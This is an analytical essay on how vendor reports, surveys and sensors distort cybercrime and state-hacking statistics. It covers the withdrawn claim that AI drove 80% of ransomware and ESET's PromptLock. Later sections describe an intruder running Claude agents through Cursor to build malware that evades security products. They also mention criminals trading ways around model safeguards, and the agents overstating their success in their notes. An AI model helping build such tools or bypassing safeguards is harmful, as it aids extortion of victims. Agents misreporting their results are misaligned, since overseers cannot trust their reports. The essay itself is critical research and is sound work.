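Researchers who need data on state hacking still draw mostly on vendors' reports. Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats*, analysed 1,509 reports from 2014 to 2023. They judged 93.6% of the reports highly credible because these came from reputable security companies, government agencies or trustworthy news sources. They acknowledged possible selection bias but believed that the collection "provides a representative sample", although a collection of credible reports can still be unrepresentative.

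Some of the findings of Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues may describe the reporting more than the attackers. They found that attacks on the ten most-targeted countries fell steadily, from 157 in 2020 to 67 in 2023, but the number of reports they had collected also fell, from 207 to 74. APT28 ranks second among their most active groups, with 64 campaigns, as one would expect if vendors wrote about it more readily than about others. Governments and businesses top their list of targets. In the larger collection assembled by Suarez-Roman and colleagues, the leading victims were likewise government bodies (21.8% of reports on attacks), technology and telecoms firms (15.2%) and financial firms (14.9%). These are the customers vendors most want, but they also have the most to steal, so the ranking could reflect either what vendors choose to report or whom attackers choose to target. Repression does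 appear in the data of Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues, who counted 29 cases of Russian groups attacking targets in Russia and 21 of Chinese groups attacking targets in China, and gave the pursuit of dissidents and human rights activists as one reason.

They also found that China had attacked the United States 31 times as often as the reverse. That ratio depends on who is willing to publish reports on American operations. Yoffe, Matania and Sommer (2025), in *The rise of responsible behavior*, studied Western vendors' reports on Western hacking groups from 2010 to 2022 and found that the reports had become fewer and less detailed. They attribute the change to geopolitical considerations, which had come to matter more alongside the earlier business motives. This supports the idea that vendors favour stories about their customers' adversaries, but it suggests that national loyalty plays a part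 as well as marketing. According to Maschmeyer and Smeets, in *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*, the Russian company Kaspersky has published on several Western operations that hardly anyone else reported. When CyberScoop questioned Kaspersky and Microsoft, Kaspersky replied that it detects malicious programs whatever their origin. Microsoft did not explain whether it tells the US government about espionage operations that it doesn't document publicly.

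Journalists then choose which of the reported operations to cover. Maschmeyer and Smeets counted news stories about operations that vendors had reported and tested which features predicted heavy coverage. The use of zero-days did, which fits the preference for novelty. Attacks on military or financial targets got less coverage than others, and attribution to Russia, China, Iran or North Korea made no significant difference. The other two criteria, target and attribution, therefore don't explain journalists' choices well. They may still explain vendors' choices, because the study covered only operations that vendors had already chosen to report.

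### Has the coverage improved?

Vendors have paid more attention to civil society since 2018, so the figure of 13% is a poor guide to what they publish today. The guidance from CISA and its partners cites Microsoft's finding that non-governmental organisations and think tanks were the second most frequent targets of state hackers in 2023, after the technology sector. It also cites figures from Cloudflare, which protects websites against floods of malicious traffic. In the second quarter of 2023, such traffic made up a larger share of visits to the sites of non-profit organisations than to those of any industry. Recorded Future (2025), writing about the commercial spyware trade, reports that more than 80 countries have used commercial hacking tools and warns of widespread human rights abuses.

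The old pattern persists, however. Microsoft's category combines activists with think tanks, some of which are closer to governments than to a protest movement. CrowdStrike's figures, in the same guidance, list eleven state-backed groups as potential threats to non-governmental organisations but only two that target dissidents. The agencies cite "industry reporting" when they say that attacks on civil society come predominantly from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. An appendix cites think tank research that numerous other countries use digital tools to silence dissent abroad. This official advice to the victims therefore contains the same split between commercial and independent sources that Maschmeyer and colleagues found.

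Thales, which itself sells security services, warns in *Civil society* that commercial reports tend to focus on sectors that can afford threat intelligence. Cybersecurity Dive adds that neglecting organisations with small budgets can also hurt paying customers, because those organisations' risks spread along the supply chain.

Several vendors also offer free services to civil society. Cisco, for example, investigates suspected spyware for people who email it, and the agencies' guidance lists its address alongside the helplines of Access Now and Amnesty International. *A tale of two cybers* welcomes such programmes but doubts that they can override the market's priorities. The programmes do let vendors see attacks on the activists they help, but the vendors still decide whether to publish what they find. Reporting a $1,000 phishing campaign through a free helpline would not make it any more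 novel.

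## Industry estimates of cybercrime losses and attack numbers

Estimates of cybercrime losses and attack numbers depend on surveys, sensors and definitions, so a vendor could publish every case it saw and still get them badly wrong. Universities and governments can make the same mistakes as easily as vendors. Researchers had found most of these problems before criminals had useful AI.

### Loss surveys

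Many estimates of the cost of cybercrime come from asking a sample of people how much they lost and scaling up the answers. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why this method works for voting intentions but not for losses. Every answer counts equally in an election poll, but in a loss survey nearly everyone answers zero and a few victims account for most of the total.

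If a firm surveys 1,000 people to estimate losses across a population of 200 million, each respondent represents 200,000 people, so every dollar a respondent claims to have lost adds $200,000 to the estimate. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion. That person may have lied or misunderstood the question. Even a truthful answer inflates the estimate if fewer than 200,000 people in the country lost that much.

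Someone who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but can overstate it by any amount, so errors in survey answers tend to raise the average rather than cancel out. The average can also be too low if the sample happens to miss the people with the largest losses. If losses were as concentrated as American household wealth, 0.01% of people would account for 11% of the total, and only about one in ten samples of 1,000 people would include any of them.

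Even a large survey can include very few victims. The commercial research firm Javelin questioned 4,000 people, but Florêncio and Herley calculate that only about three were phishing victims. Victims may also be more likely than others to respond. If they are five times as likely, a rare crime will look about five times as common as it is, just as selective publication inflates the share of AI cases. Florêncio and Herley suspect this happened in a 2007 survey by the research firm Gartner, whose estimated rate of phishing victims was ten times that of other methods.

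Government surveys have the same problems. The US Federal Trade Commission's estimate of losses from identity theft fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then rose to $54 billion in 2008. For the 2006 estimate, the commission discarded two of nearly 5,000 answers. Including them would have added $37.3 billion, bringing the total to about $53 billion, close to the other two estimates. The commission sells no security products, so this kind of error doesn't require a commercial motive. Commercial interest can still affect which estimates people hear about, because anyone who wants an alarming figure has many to choose from. Florêncio and Herley found claims made within two years of each other that ranged from $560 million to $1 trillion.

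"Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys" recommends ignoring any survey that does not disclose its methods or that reports the average loss without the median. Gartner's 2007 survey reported an average of $857 and a median of $200, which suggests that a few large answers dominated the average. Bigger samples help, but the US Justice Department's 2008 survey of 56,480 people was still too small to measure phishing losses, which by the paper's estimate would require more than a million respondents.

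Later rounds of that government survey give different impressions of identity theft depending on which statistic is quoted. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) reports that the average cost per victim fell from $1,110 in 2008 to about $245 in 2016, yet the number of victims reached 23.9 million in the latest round. A vendor could truthfully publicise the number of victims and omit the fall in average cost.

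Insurance claims are an incomplete record of cyber losses, even though insurers have a reason to check them. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), a study of such claims, explains that insured losses leave out any amount below a policy's deductible or above its limit. The limit removes the large losses that matter most to the total. Many claims are also still open and contain only estimates or placeholder values. The researchers therefore ranked incidents by a weighted count of the organisations that claimed, instead of by money lost.

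### Detica's £27 billion and the reply

In February 2011 the British government announced that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year, about 1.8% of its economic output. The figure came from a report by Detica, a security vendor owned by the defence company BAE, and an office within the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office's *Report released into the cost of cyber crime* (2011) described it as the first joint government and industry report on the subject. Information Age's *Cost of cyber crime is not science fiction, says Detica* breaks the estimate down into £21 billion for businesses, £3.1 billion for citizens and £2.2 billion for the government. It also quotes Peter Sommer of the London School of Economics, who called the report "a grubby piece of puffery".

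About £19 billion of the business losses came from the theft of intellectual property, industrial espionage and extortion. For intellectual property theft, the largest part, Detica assumed that thieves took a percentage of companies' turnover, according to slides from the University of Cambridge.

Mark Welland, the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser, asked a group of researchers for more defensible numbers, which led to the 2012 paper *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* by Anderson, Barton and colleagues. These researchers had a point of view too. *Debunking cybercrime myths*, a post on their blog Light Blue Touchpaper, said the paper set out to debunk "scaremongering" by governments and defence contractors.

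Their method separates four amounts that headline totals often mix together. In the case of a phishing attack on a bank's customers, these are:

- *Criminal revenue:* the money the criminals take from accounts.
- *Direct losses:* everything the victims lose, including that money and the time they and the bank spend restoring access.
- *Indirect losses:* costs to society that don't depend on any particular attack, such as the savings a bank forgoes when nervous customers refuse to use its website.
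- *Defence costs:* spending on prevention, such as spam filters, antivirus software and police work.

To work out what a crime costs society, the researchers add up everything on this list except criminal revenue, which direct losses already include. Criminals use botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, for many kinds of crime, so Anderson and colleagues counted the cost of botnets separately to avoid repeating it under each crime. Separating defence costs from losses matters when a vendor quotes a total, because a total that includes defence costs rises whenever vendors sell more products, even if criminals steal no more than before.

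The researchers could measure some crimes without surveys. One team studying illegal online pharmacies placed test orders and noticed that each new customer received the next number in a sequence. The difference between the numbers on two test orders showed roughly how many other people had ordered in between. The team estimated more than 82,000 orders a month across seven sales networks. Leaked accounts from one network later let researchers correct for orders that customers had abandoned or banks had declined. Anderson and colleagues estimated the trade's worldwide revenue at $288 million a year.

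Anderson and colleagues found that old crimes which had moved online, such as tax and welfare fraud, cost each citizen a few hundred dollars a year, while payment card fraud and similar crimes cost tens of dollars. Purely digital crimes earned criminals perhaps a couple of dollars per citizen in total, but the indirect and defence costs were at least ten times that. For example, the network behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion preventing spam. They concluded that countries should perhaps spend less on products such as antivirus software and much more on catching criminals.

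The critics gave no figure for industrial espionage and extortion because they found no reliable evidence. That removed most of Detica's total, but it didn't show that these losses were zero. They also argued that extortion was hard to get away with because criminals struggle to launder the ransom. This argument soon became outdated, as ransomware gangs began collecting payments in cryptocurrency. The critics' estimate for fraud against the government was higher than Detica's, at about £9 billion for tax and welfare fraud together.

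Some of their own figures were weak, and they usually said so. Their phishing estimate multiplied the number of victims by an average loss from Gartner that they called "extremely suspect" in a footnote. They chose $50 million for British losses to advance-fee fraud, in which victims pay a small sum to release an imaginary fortune, but admitted they had "no real evidence" for that figure. They refused to add up their table because they feared people would quote the total without its caveats.

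The paper also contains a rare example of researchers discounting a figure because its source had a commercial interest. Cybersource, which sold fraud prevention to online shops, had found that merchants rejected 4.3% of orders for fear of fraud. Anderson and colleagues thought this was at the high end of the plausible range and used 2% for a capable firm. The adjustment is sensible, but its size is a guess. Commercial interest can also lower figures. British banks reported falling card fraud after 2008, and the researchers suspected that part of the fall came from banks shifting losses onto shops and cardholders.

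Detica's estimate clearly lacked support, but it is less clear that commercial interest was the cause. Most of the estimated losses fell on businesses, which are potential customers for a security vendor. However, a government department put its name to the same figure, and nobody has shown that Detica chose assumptions it did not believe.

*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise seven years later and found much the same pattern of costs per citizen. Victim surveys had by then confirmed the earlier study's guess that about half of all property crime was online. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. A vendor could report a crisis by citing only the increase in value.

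### Recent global estimates

The range of published estimates has widened since then. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* reproduces a forecast by the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures that costs will grow by 2.5% a year until 2031. That implies a cost of about $10.8 trillion in 2026.

Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, reviewed 27 estimates and concluded that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, less than a twentieth of the industry estimate of over $10 trillion. They scaled up a British government survey of businesses and an American academic survey of individuals to get $200 billion each, then added $100 billion for spending on defence. Their figure is lower partly because it excludes indirect costs such as stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. They also warn that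 vendors may inflate their estimates for publicity.

Lukosiute and colleagues' own estimate still depends on victims' unchecked answers and on the assumption that other countries resemble Britain and the United States. Its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Some AI developers' safety policies call for extra precautions if a model could cause damage on the order of $100 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that AI would reach that level by increasing cybercrime by 20%, but the total is too uncertain for anyone to detect such an increase. A claim that AI has already raised global losses by some percentage therefore needs other evidence. The researchers suggest looking for AI-generated code in malware and for changes in whom fraud operations hire.

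A very high estimate does not prove a commercial motive. NIST, the American standards agency, has published an estimate that would put the cost of cybercrime to the United States above the entire output of the country's construction industry. It objects to some estimates' assumption that cybercrime cannot cost more than car crashes or petty theft, because ordinary thieves have to be physically present, which limits what they can take. NIST also complains that most other estimates, including widely cited ones, lack technical details about data collection and analysis.

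Official publications often repeat figures without such details. In *Tracking the unseen*, an essay published by a United Nations crime research institute, Doyle and Moschetta (2026) write that American victims reported more than $16 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The next sentence gives the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's figure of more than $442 billion stolen worldwide in 2024–25. The essay does not explain the method behind either number. The two figures do not measure the same thing, because the FBI's total covers only people who complained. The bureau's newer count of AI-related complaints has the same limit.

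### Two paid feeds on the same attackers

Attack counts have a different weakness, because each firm sees only a small part of what happens. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020), mentioned earlier, compared the paid indicator feeds of two leading vendors and found an average overlap of only 2.5% to 4.0% for the 22 attackers that both claimed to track. The paid feeds also had almost nothing in common with four large free ones. When an indicator did appear in both paid feeds, the second vendor listed it on average about a month after the first.

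A method ecologists use to count fish can illustrate what such a low overlap could mean. Suppose each vendor lists 1,000 indicators for one attacker, and 30 appear on both lists. If each list were a random sample of everything the attacker used, the 3% overlap would suggest that each vendor had found only about 3% of the total, or 1,000 of some 33,000 indicators. But real feeds are not random samples. Vendors with different customers see different attacks, which lowers the overlap, and they may disagree about which attacks belong to which group. The calculation therefore can't give a reliable total, but it shows that even a long list may be far from complete.

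Bouwman and colleagues' comparison is evidence of the two vendors' limited visibility, and the result could have arisen without either vendor exaggerating. Commercial incentives help explain why the problem persists. The researchers interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds and found that they judged the feeds mostly by informal rules of thumb, not by the quality measures academics had proposed. A vendor therefore gains little from proving that its coverage is better.

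Other research supports the finding about coverage. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019) tested a broad range of public and commercial feeds and found significant limitations in using them for their stated purposes. Pooling data can help. *Helping hands*, by Bouwman and Le Pochat, studied a community that shared threat information during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing detection systems already knew 58.4% of the web domains on the community's blocklist, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The domains these systems did not already know may have been new discoveries, although some could have been false alarms.

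### Industry and academic counts of denial-of-service attacks

A distributed denial-of-service attack floods a website or network with traffic from many computers until it stops working. Firms that sell protection against these attacks regularly publish counts of them, and universities run their own sensors, so outsiders can compare the two. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki et al., 2024) examined 24 reports from 22 vendors, mostly about 2022, and compared ten academic and commercial datasets from 2019 to mid-2023.

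In a direct-path denial-of-service attack, the attacker's machines send traffic straight to the victim. In a reflection attack, they send requests to other people's servers with the victim's address as the return address, so the servers' much larger replies go to the victim. Each academic sensor detects mainly one type. Universities watch blocks of unused internet addresses, which receive stray replies from the victims of some direct-path attacks, and run decoy servers that attackers try to use for reflection. Protection firms can see both types in traffic on its way to their customers.

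Most of the vendors' reports described an overall increase in attacks. The longer-term data broadly supported this for direct-path attacks, which rose over the whole period in four of the five sources. Attack counts from the fifth, the protection firm Akamai, fell slightly. Akamai's service suits only customers that own a block of internet addresses, so it sees an unusual set of victims. For reflection attacks, all five sources showed a rise in 2020 and a fall in 2021, but they diverged after that.

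The sources agreed much less about who had been attacked. The four academic sensors recorded 28.5 million targets, counting each address once per day, but only 0.55% of those targets appeared in all four datasets. Much of this disagreement arose because the sensors detect different types of attack. But even the two sets of decoy servers, which detect the same type, shared only a little over half their targets.

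Hiesgen and colleagues also compared these targets with private data by giving the academic list to Netscout, another protection firm, which checked it against part of its own records. Netscout confirmed only 2% to 6% of each academic sensor's targets, but 20% of those that all four sensors had seen, which probably suffered the largest attacks. The academic sensors together had seen 23% of the targets in Netscout's sample.

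Some of the disagreement comes from differences in definition, which would exist even without commercial incentives. One set of decoy servers counts an attack after five packets of data, while another requires 100. An earlier study cited by Hiesgen and colleagues found that the choice of definition alone changed the number of targets by 15% to 45%.

The vendors' written reports showed stronger signs of commercial distortion. None fully explained how the firm identified attacks or discussed the limits of its analysis. Reports switched between percentages and absolute numbers to suit their message, so a 500% increase might describe a small change. They also did not compare attacks with the growth of internet traffic or of the firm's customer base, so readers cannot tell whether attacks rose relative to either. Hiesgen and colleagues were most concerned that some firms chose numbers to convince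 readers that attacks were increasing. They suggest that marketing concerns may lead firms to revise technical staff's writing, but they do not say how many of the 24 reports this affected. Four of the paper's 17 authors worked for Netscout or Akamai, which makes the criticism more credible because it reflects badly on their own industry.

Vendors sometimes reported good news. Netscout announced a 17% fall in reflection attacks in 2022 and credited an industry campaign against faked sender addresses. The other sources also recorded falls of varying size between 2021 and 2022. It is less certain that the campaign caused these falls, and reflection attacks rose again in 2023 in four of the five sources.

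The paper's own trend lines are not adjusted for growth in traffic, customers or sensor coverage either. A rising line for Netscout could therefore mean that attackers became more active, that Netscout monitored more networks, or both.

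## Two claims about AI ransomware in 2025

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. In 2025, a working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security vendor Safe Security attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI, and another vendor, ESET, announced the first AI-powered ransomware. The 80% figure came from a definition so loose that almost any attack could qualify. ESET's program was real, but university researchers had written it, and nobody had seen a criminal use it.

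### How the authors reached 80%

Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, counted 2,811 ransomware attacks and linked 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to AI. Two of the four authors worked at MIT and two at Safe Security, which sells software for estimating a company's cyber risk. The team labelled eight criminal groups as AI users, with a footnote for each, and counted every attack by those groups as AI-linked. They do not report examining individual attacks for signs of AI.

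| Group | Attacks | Source cited for its use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government page |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government page |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 189 | US government page |
| BlackBasta | 155 | US government page |
| Cactus | 93 | Vendor's account of an attack it detected |
| DragonForce | 84 | Vendor's page on an attack against one company |
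| FunkSec | 74 | Vendor's report on the group |
| **Total** | **2,272** | |

Elsewhere in the paper the figures for ALPHV and BlackBasta are the other way round, which leaves the total unchanged.

A group's label is a poor guide to its individual attacks because many ransomware groups rent their software to affiliates, who break into networks in their own ways. If one LockBit affiliate had asked a chatbot to polish one email, all 815 LockBit attacks would have counted as using AI. If all eight groups used AI, but only in one attack out of twenty, the method would still give 81%, when the true figure would be about 114 attacks, or 4%.

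The labels had little support. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who responds to ransomware incidents for a living, reported that the four US government pages never mention AI. The page on RansomHub, CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2024), describes in detail the software flaws, guessed passwords and hacking tools that the group's affiliates used, and it does not mention AI. The four groups account for 1,707 of the attacks, and without them the count falls to 565 of 2,811, or 20%.

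The source for Cactus, Darktrace's *What is CACTUS Ransomware?*, is no better. The only AI it mentions is Darktrace's own product, which the vendor credits with spotting the attack. Without Cactus, the share is 17%. Judging by its title, the page on Akira is a forecast for 2025, so it can't show what Akira did in 2024. Dropping Akira as well leaves 158 attacks, a share of under 6%.

These smaller percentages show only how much of the 80% had no evidence behind it. They don't estimate how often criminals used AI, because every attack by the remaining groups is still counted as an AI attack, and a group may have used AI without any government agency noticing.

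The 80% figure also used the wrong denominator. The 2,811 attacks are the 2024 total for only ten groups, listed in a later table in the paper. Eight of those groups make up the 80%, and the other two, Play and Medusa, carried out the remaining 539 attacks. But the table's heading calls all ten groups "AI associated", which would make the share 100%. The count also omits Clop, a gang whose software the paper presents as a strong example of AI-powered ransomware. The paper says the ten groups carried out almost 80% of all ransomware attacks. If that is right, there were about 3,500 attacks in total, and the eight groups carried out 65% of them.

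The table published by Siegel and colleagues doesn't show the surge they described. The eight groups carried out 2,262 of the ten groups' 2,751 attacks in 2023, so by their method the AI share fell slightly, from 82% to 81%. The 2023 figures are also doubtful because they include 117 attacks by RansomHub, which according to CISA began in February 2024. CISA says the group's software was formerly called Cyclops and Knight, so the researchers may have counted attacks under those names, but they don't explain this.

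### How the figure spread

The claim grew stronger as people repeated it, starting within the paper. In the body, Siegel and colleagues attributed the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", which describes the groups behind them, but in the executive summary they wrote that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". MIT Sloan's website then promoted the paper in a post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to The Register's account, preserved in Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*.

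The vendor, Safe Security, went further in *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity*, which described AI as "responsible for automating over 80% of ransomware operations". The page also described the company's Threat Center, the product in which it kept the ransomware data, and ended with an invitation to book a demonstration. The working paper made a gentler version of the same pitch by including automated, AI-driven measurement of risk among its recommended defences, with a footnote pointing to a Safe Security page.

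Trade publications picked up the figure in September 2025. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, assured readers, "This statistic isn't theoretical". On the same day, Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, reported a sharp increase in attacks using AI, which the paper's numbers do not support. Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) opened by crediting MIT Sloan alone, so readers who would have discounted a vendor's figure were not warned that a vendor was involved. The claim also reached investors through Mugglehead's *Eight out of 10 latest ransomware attacks are AI-powered, MIT says*.

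Few of these outlets seem to have corrected their stories. Sivesind's article still carried the figure uncorrected in March 2026, and Mugglehead's was still online that July. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* points out that one TechRadar writer covered both the claim and its collapse. The second article criticised the figure that "several outlets" had cited but did not mention that TechRadar was one of them.

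### The objections and the withdrawal

Beaumont called the findings "almost complete nonsense" and said he monitored many of the groups himself. Marcus Hutchins, who also tracks ransomware groups for work, objected that a group seemed to qualify if it had ever used AI for anything, and that the paper never explained the method for establishing even that. He added that several of the groups it cited had died out before 2023, one before the first GPT model existed.

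The defunct groups do not affect the 80% figure, because the paper uses them as examples of AI-powered malware and does not count them. But the examples show how loosely the paper uses the term "AI-powered". It applies the term to WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs that spread around the world in 2017. It also presents LockBit's habit of encrypting files at night, at weekends and on holidays as an AI model's decision, although a person could easily choose those times.

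Beaumont also reported that MIT and Safe Security were linked through an advisory board. According to Techzine, two MIT professors sat on the company's board and the company was funding the collaboration. The paper's cover names the two Safe Security employees among the authors, so readers could see that a vendor had taken part. Neither the cover nor the executive summary mentions MIT's connection to the company.

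This makes commercial influence plausible but doesn't prove it. Safe Security gained from a high number and used it to sell software, but nobody has shown that the authors knew the number was wrong. Careless labelling could have produced it at a university with no sponsor. The missing method matters more here than the vendor's interest, because it would have discredited the claim whoever had made it.

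MIT Sloan took the paper down that autumn and posted a note promising an update. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Siegel replied that the team was "working as fast as possible to provide an updated version". He said the paper's main points were that criminals are increasingly using AI in ransomware, that somebody should find a way to measure this, and that companies can prepare now. With the second point he conceded most of the criticism, since the paper had presented a measurement to two decimal places.

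No revised version of the paper seems to have followed. MIT Sloan rewrote and retitled its promotional post. The new version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, omits the percentage but keeps the paper's three recommended kinds of defence. In May 2026 it still had an editor's note that an update was coming. The Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (2025) newsletter for the last quarter of 2025 lists other work by Siegel and Zeijlemaker but not this paper.

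### PromptLock

The second claim began with a program that researchers at ESET (2025) found in August 2025 on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. They named it PromptLock. Instead of the prewritten instructions found in ordinary ransomware, PromptLock contained prompts, which it sent to an open model from OpenAI called gpt-oss-20b. The model wrote small scripts, and PromptLock ran them to list the files on the computer, inspect them, copy some of them out and encrypt them. The program used a locally run copy of the model, so no AI developer would have had a log of the conversation.

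ESET called PromptLock the first known AI-powered ransomware. In the same announcement, ESET said that nobody had spotted the malware in actual attacks, that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work, and that its function for destroying data did not seem to exist yet. ESET also published the fingerprints of seven files.

According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned two days after its announcement that doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues at New York University had built the program, which they called Ransomware 3.0, to show that a language model could carry out a complete attack. On 3 September ESET added a note to its page saying that the researchers had contacted it and that their prototype closely resembled the samples. ESET said this supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. It also said "our findings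 remain valid" because the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

That defence is fair about the software, since ESET had described the program correctly and guessed its purpose correctly. Calling it a "case" is harder to defend, because most readers would take a case of ransomware to involve a criminal and a victim. ESET's announcement encouraged that reading by moving straight from the program to how AI "could supercharge ransomware". The university had its own reasons to publicise the episode, which brought a doctoral project a great deal of attention.

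ESET's claim held up much better than the 80% figure, even though it came from a vendor working without a university partner. This was because ESET published enough about the files for anyone who recognised them to tell the company whose they were, and somebody did within days. Nobody could have checked the 2,272 attacks this way, because Siegel and colleagues never said what AI had done in any of them.

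Coverage repeated ESET's headline more often than its caveat. Even Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet*, a sceptical article written after MIT Sloan had withdrawn its paper, listed PromptLock as an example of AI-powered ransomware that researchers had discovered, without mentioning New York University.

### What investigators saw criminals doing

Beaumont based his criticism partly on what incident responders see. He wrote that most break-ins still began with stolen passwords or unpatched flaws in equipment exposed to the internet, and he concluded that "generative AI ransomware is not a thing."

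Later figures show attackers getting in by equally familiar methods. In a survey for Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the most common root causes were malicious email (26%) and phishing (24%), followed by exploited software flaws (18%). These figures are weak evidence about AI use, because a victim will report phishing whether or not the criminal used a chatbot to write the email.

Responders may therefore miss a good deal of AI use. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) states that AI assistance leaves no trace in the telemetry of many incidents, and that its true prevalence is probably higher than any vendor can demonstrate. A vendor has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound, because hidden uses can only add to the ones that investigators find. It also weakens Hutchins's claim that he could testify that many of the groups did not use AI, since an outside observer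 can usually testify only to having seen no sign of it.

Better evidence comes from material that criminals never meant to publish. Sophos cites leaked chats confirming that members of a ransomware group called The Gentlemen used AI for tasks such as writing scripts. In a DragonForce case that Sophos investigated, the attackers pushed for payment by sending their victim a detailed analysis of the stolen data and the legal risks it created. Sophos strongly suspects that an AI model wrote the analysis. DragonForce is one of the eight groups in the 80% paper, so the paper's label for the group may have become accurate later, for a task the paper did not describe.

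Evidence from criminal forums is mixed. Sophos has followed them since 2023 and found people selling access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and sharing ways around the models' safeguards. One recruiter, who had earlier hired blockchain developers and call-centre staff for phishing, advertised for a prompt engineer. Some other members feared that AI would take their programming work, while others dismissed it altogether. Sophos concluded that criminals were adopting AI gradually, as they would any new tool. These advertisements need the same caution as a vendor's marketing, since the people who post them are also selling something. Sophos suspected, for example, that one seller of hacking software mentioned Claude partly to seem modern.

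### An attacker's software workshop

In May 2026 Sophos found a much more substantial use of AI. An intruder had set up a device inside a customer's network and was running about a dozen AI agents on it through Cursor, a commercial coding assistant. The intruder was using them to develop malware that security products would not detect.

One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, set the rules and handled core operations, while others tested tools, managed virtual machines or wrote documentation. The agents read articles from a security firm's blog, picked out attack techniques, worked out how to reproduce each one and tried it on the virtual machines. One machine ran Sophos' protection, another ran CrowdStrike's, and a third had none. A human reviewed the results and the agents tried again. They produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 techniques. Sophos estimates that the work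 took days where a human developer would have needed weeks.

Sophos later confirmed that the same operator went on to deploy ransomware and steal data. This was AI-assisted ransomware with a real criminal behind it, though not the kind PromptLock had suggested. The operator used AI during development, and Sophos found no sign of it in the deployed malware.

Reporting an intruder inside a customer's network goes against Sophos' interest, but Sophos benefits from one of its conclusions. The agents reported in their notes that they had near-universal success against the security products, including Sophos', and Sophos replied that the evidence did not fully support this. Sophos may well be right, since models do overstate their results, but it was judging a test of its own product. It could establish the role of AI only because the attacker had left the entire working setup on a device that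 its analysts could examine.

### JadePuffer and a second "first"

Two months later, on 1 July 2026, the cloud security vendor Sysdig made a claim closer to the ones from 2025. It reported an attack in which an AI agent had explored a network, stolen passwords, moved between systems, encrypted data and delivered the ransom note. Sysdig called the attacker JadePuffer and presented the case as the first agentic ransomware, meaning ransomware that an AI agent operates. Sysdig's evidence was the attacker's behaviour. Alger (2026) reported that the code contained running commentary in plain language of the kind that models tend to write, and that the attacker went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds.

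The label overstated the agent's role. CyberScoop (2026) reported that the agent did not carry out every step. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel pointed out that a human was still directing the model and did not seem very skilled. The attacker had given no bitcoin address and stored no decryption keys, so a victim had nowhere to send a ransom and would not have got the files back by paying.

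JadePuffer also shows how one report can come to look like several. The security firm NCC Group featured the case in its July threat report, and Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) then covered it too. In October, Brandefense (2026) warned that everything known about the incident still came from a single vendor's research team.

### The sceptics' arguments a year later

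The sceptics of 2025 were right about both claims. The 80% figure had no evidence behind it, and PromptLock was not a crime. An attack by an AI agent in June 2026 doesn't change this, because it is not evidence about thousands of attacks in 2023 and 2024.

Their broader statements have held up less well. Beaumont's claim that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing" was a reasonable summary of what responders had seen at the time, but it no longer fits the case of an operator who uses a dozen agents to build tools and then extorts companies.

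The Infosecurity Magazine article gave specific, checkable reasons why AI would not soon replace human attackers. It argued that ransomware from a chatbot would be unreliable because nobody had tested it in the field. The operator in the Sophos case solved that problem by having the agents test their work against real security products. The article also argued that a human has to check models' output because they make things up. This was correct, and the agents' reports in the Sophos case overstated their success. But even with the checking, the agents saved time, if Sophos is right that weeks of work shrank to days. ZeroFox (2026), another vendor, also found that malicious code written by agents was still unreliable, and it had seen no ready-made kits for such attacks on sale in the first half of 2026.

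Another argument was that attackers depend on AI developers, who can cut them off. That is true of anyone using a commercial model, yet the operator in the Sophos case used one to get through nearly 80 modules. Criminals can also buy access through brokers, or run an open model as the New York University researchers did. The article expected open models to be less reliable than the latest commercial ones, which would hinder attackers but not necessarily stop them.

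The sceptics' complaint about method still applies to newer figures. Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) states that 65% of ransomware victims "confirmed" that AI had made the attack more effective. The figure comes from a survey of security professionals, who can see the email and the encrypted files but can rarely tell whether the attacker used a model, let alone how the attack would have gone without one.

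## Anthropic's reports on the misuse of Claude

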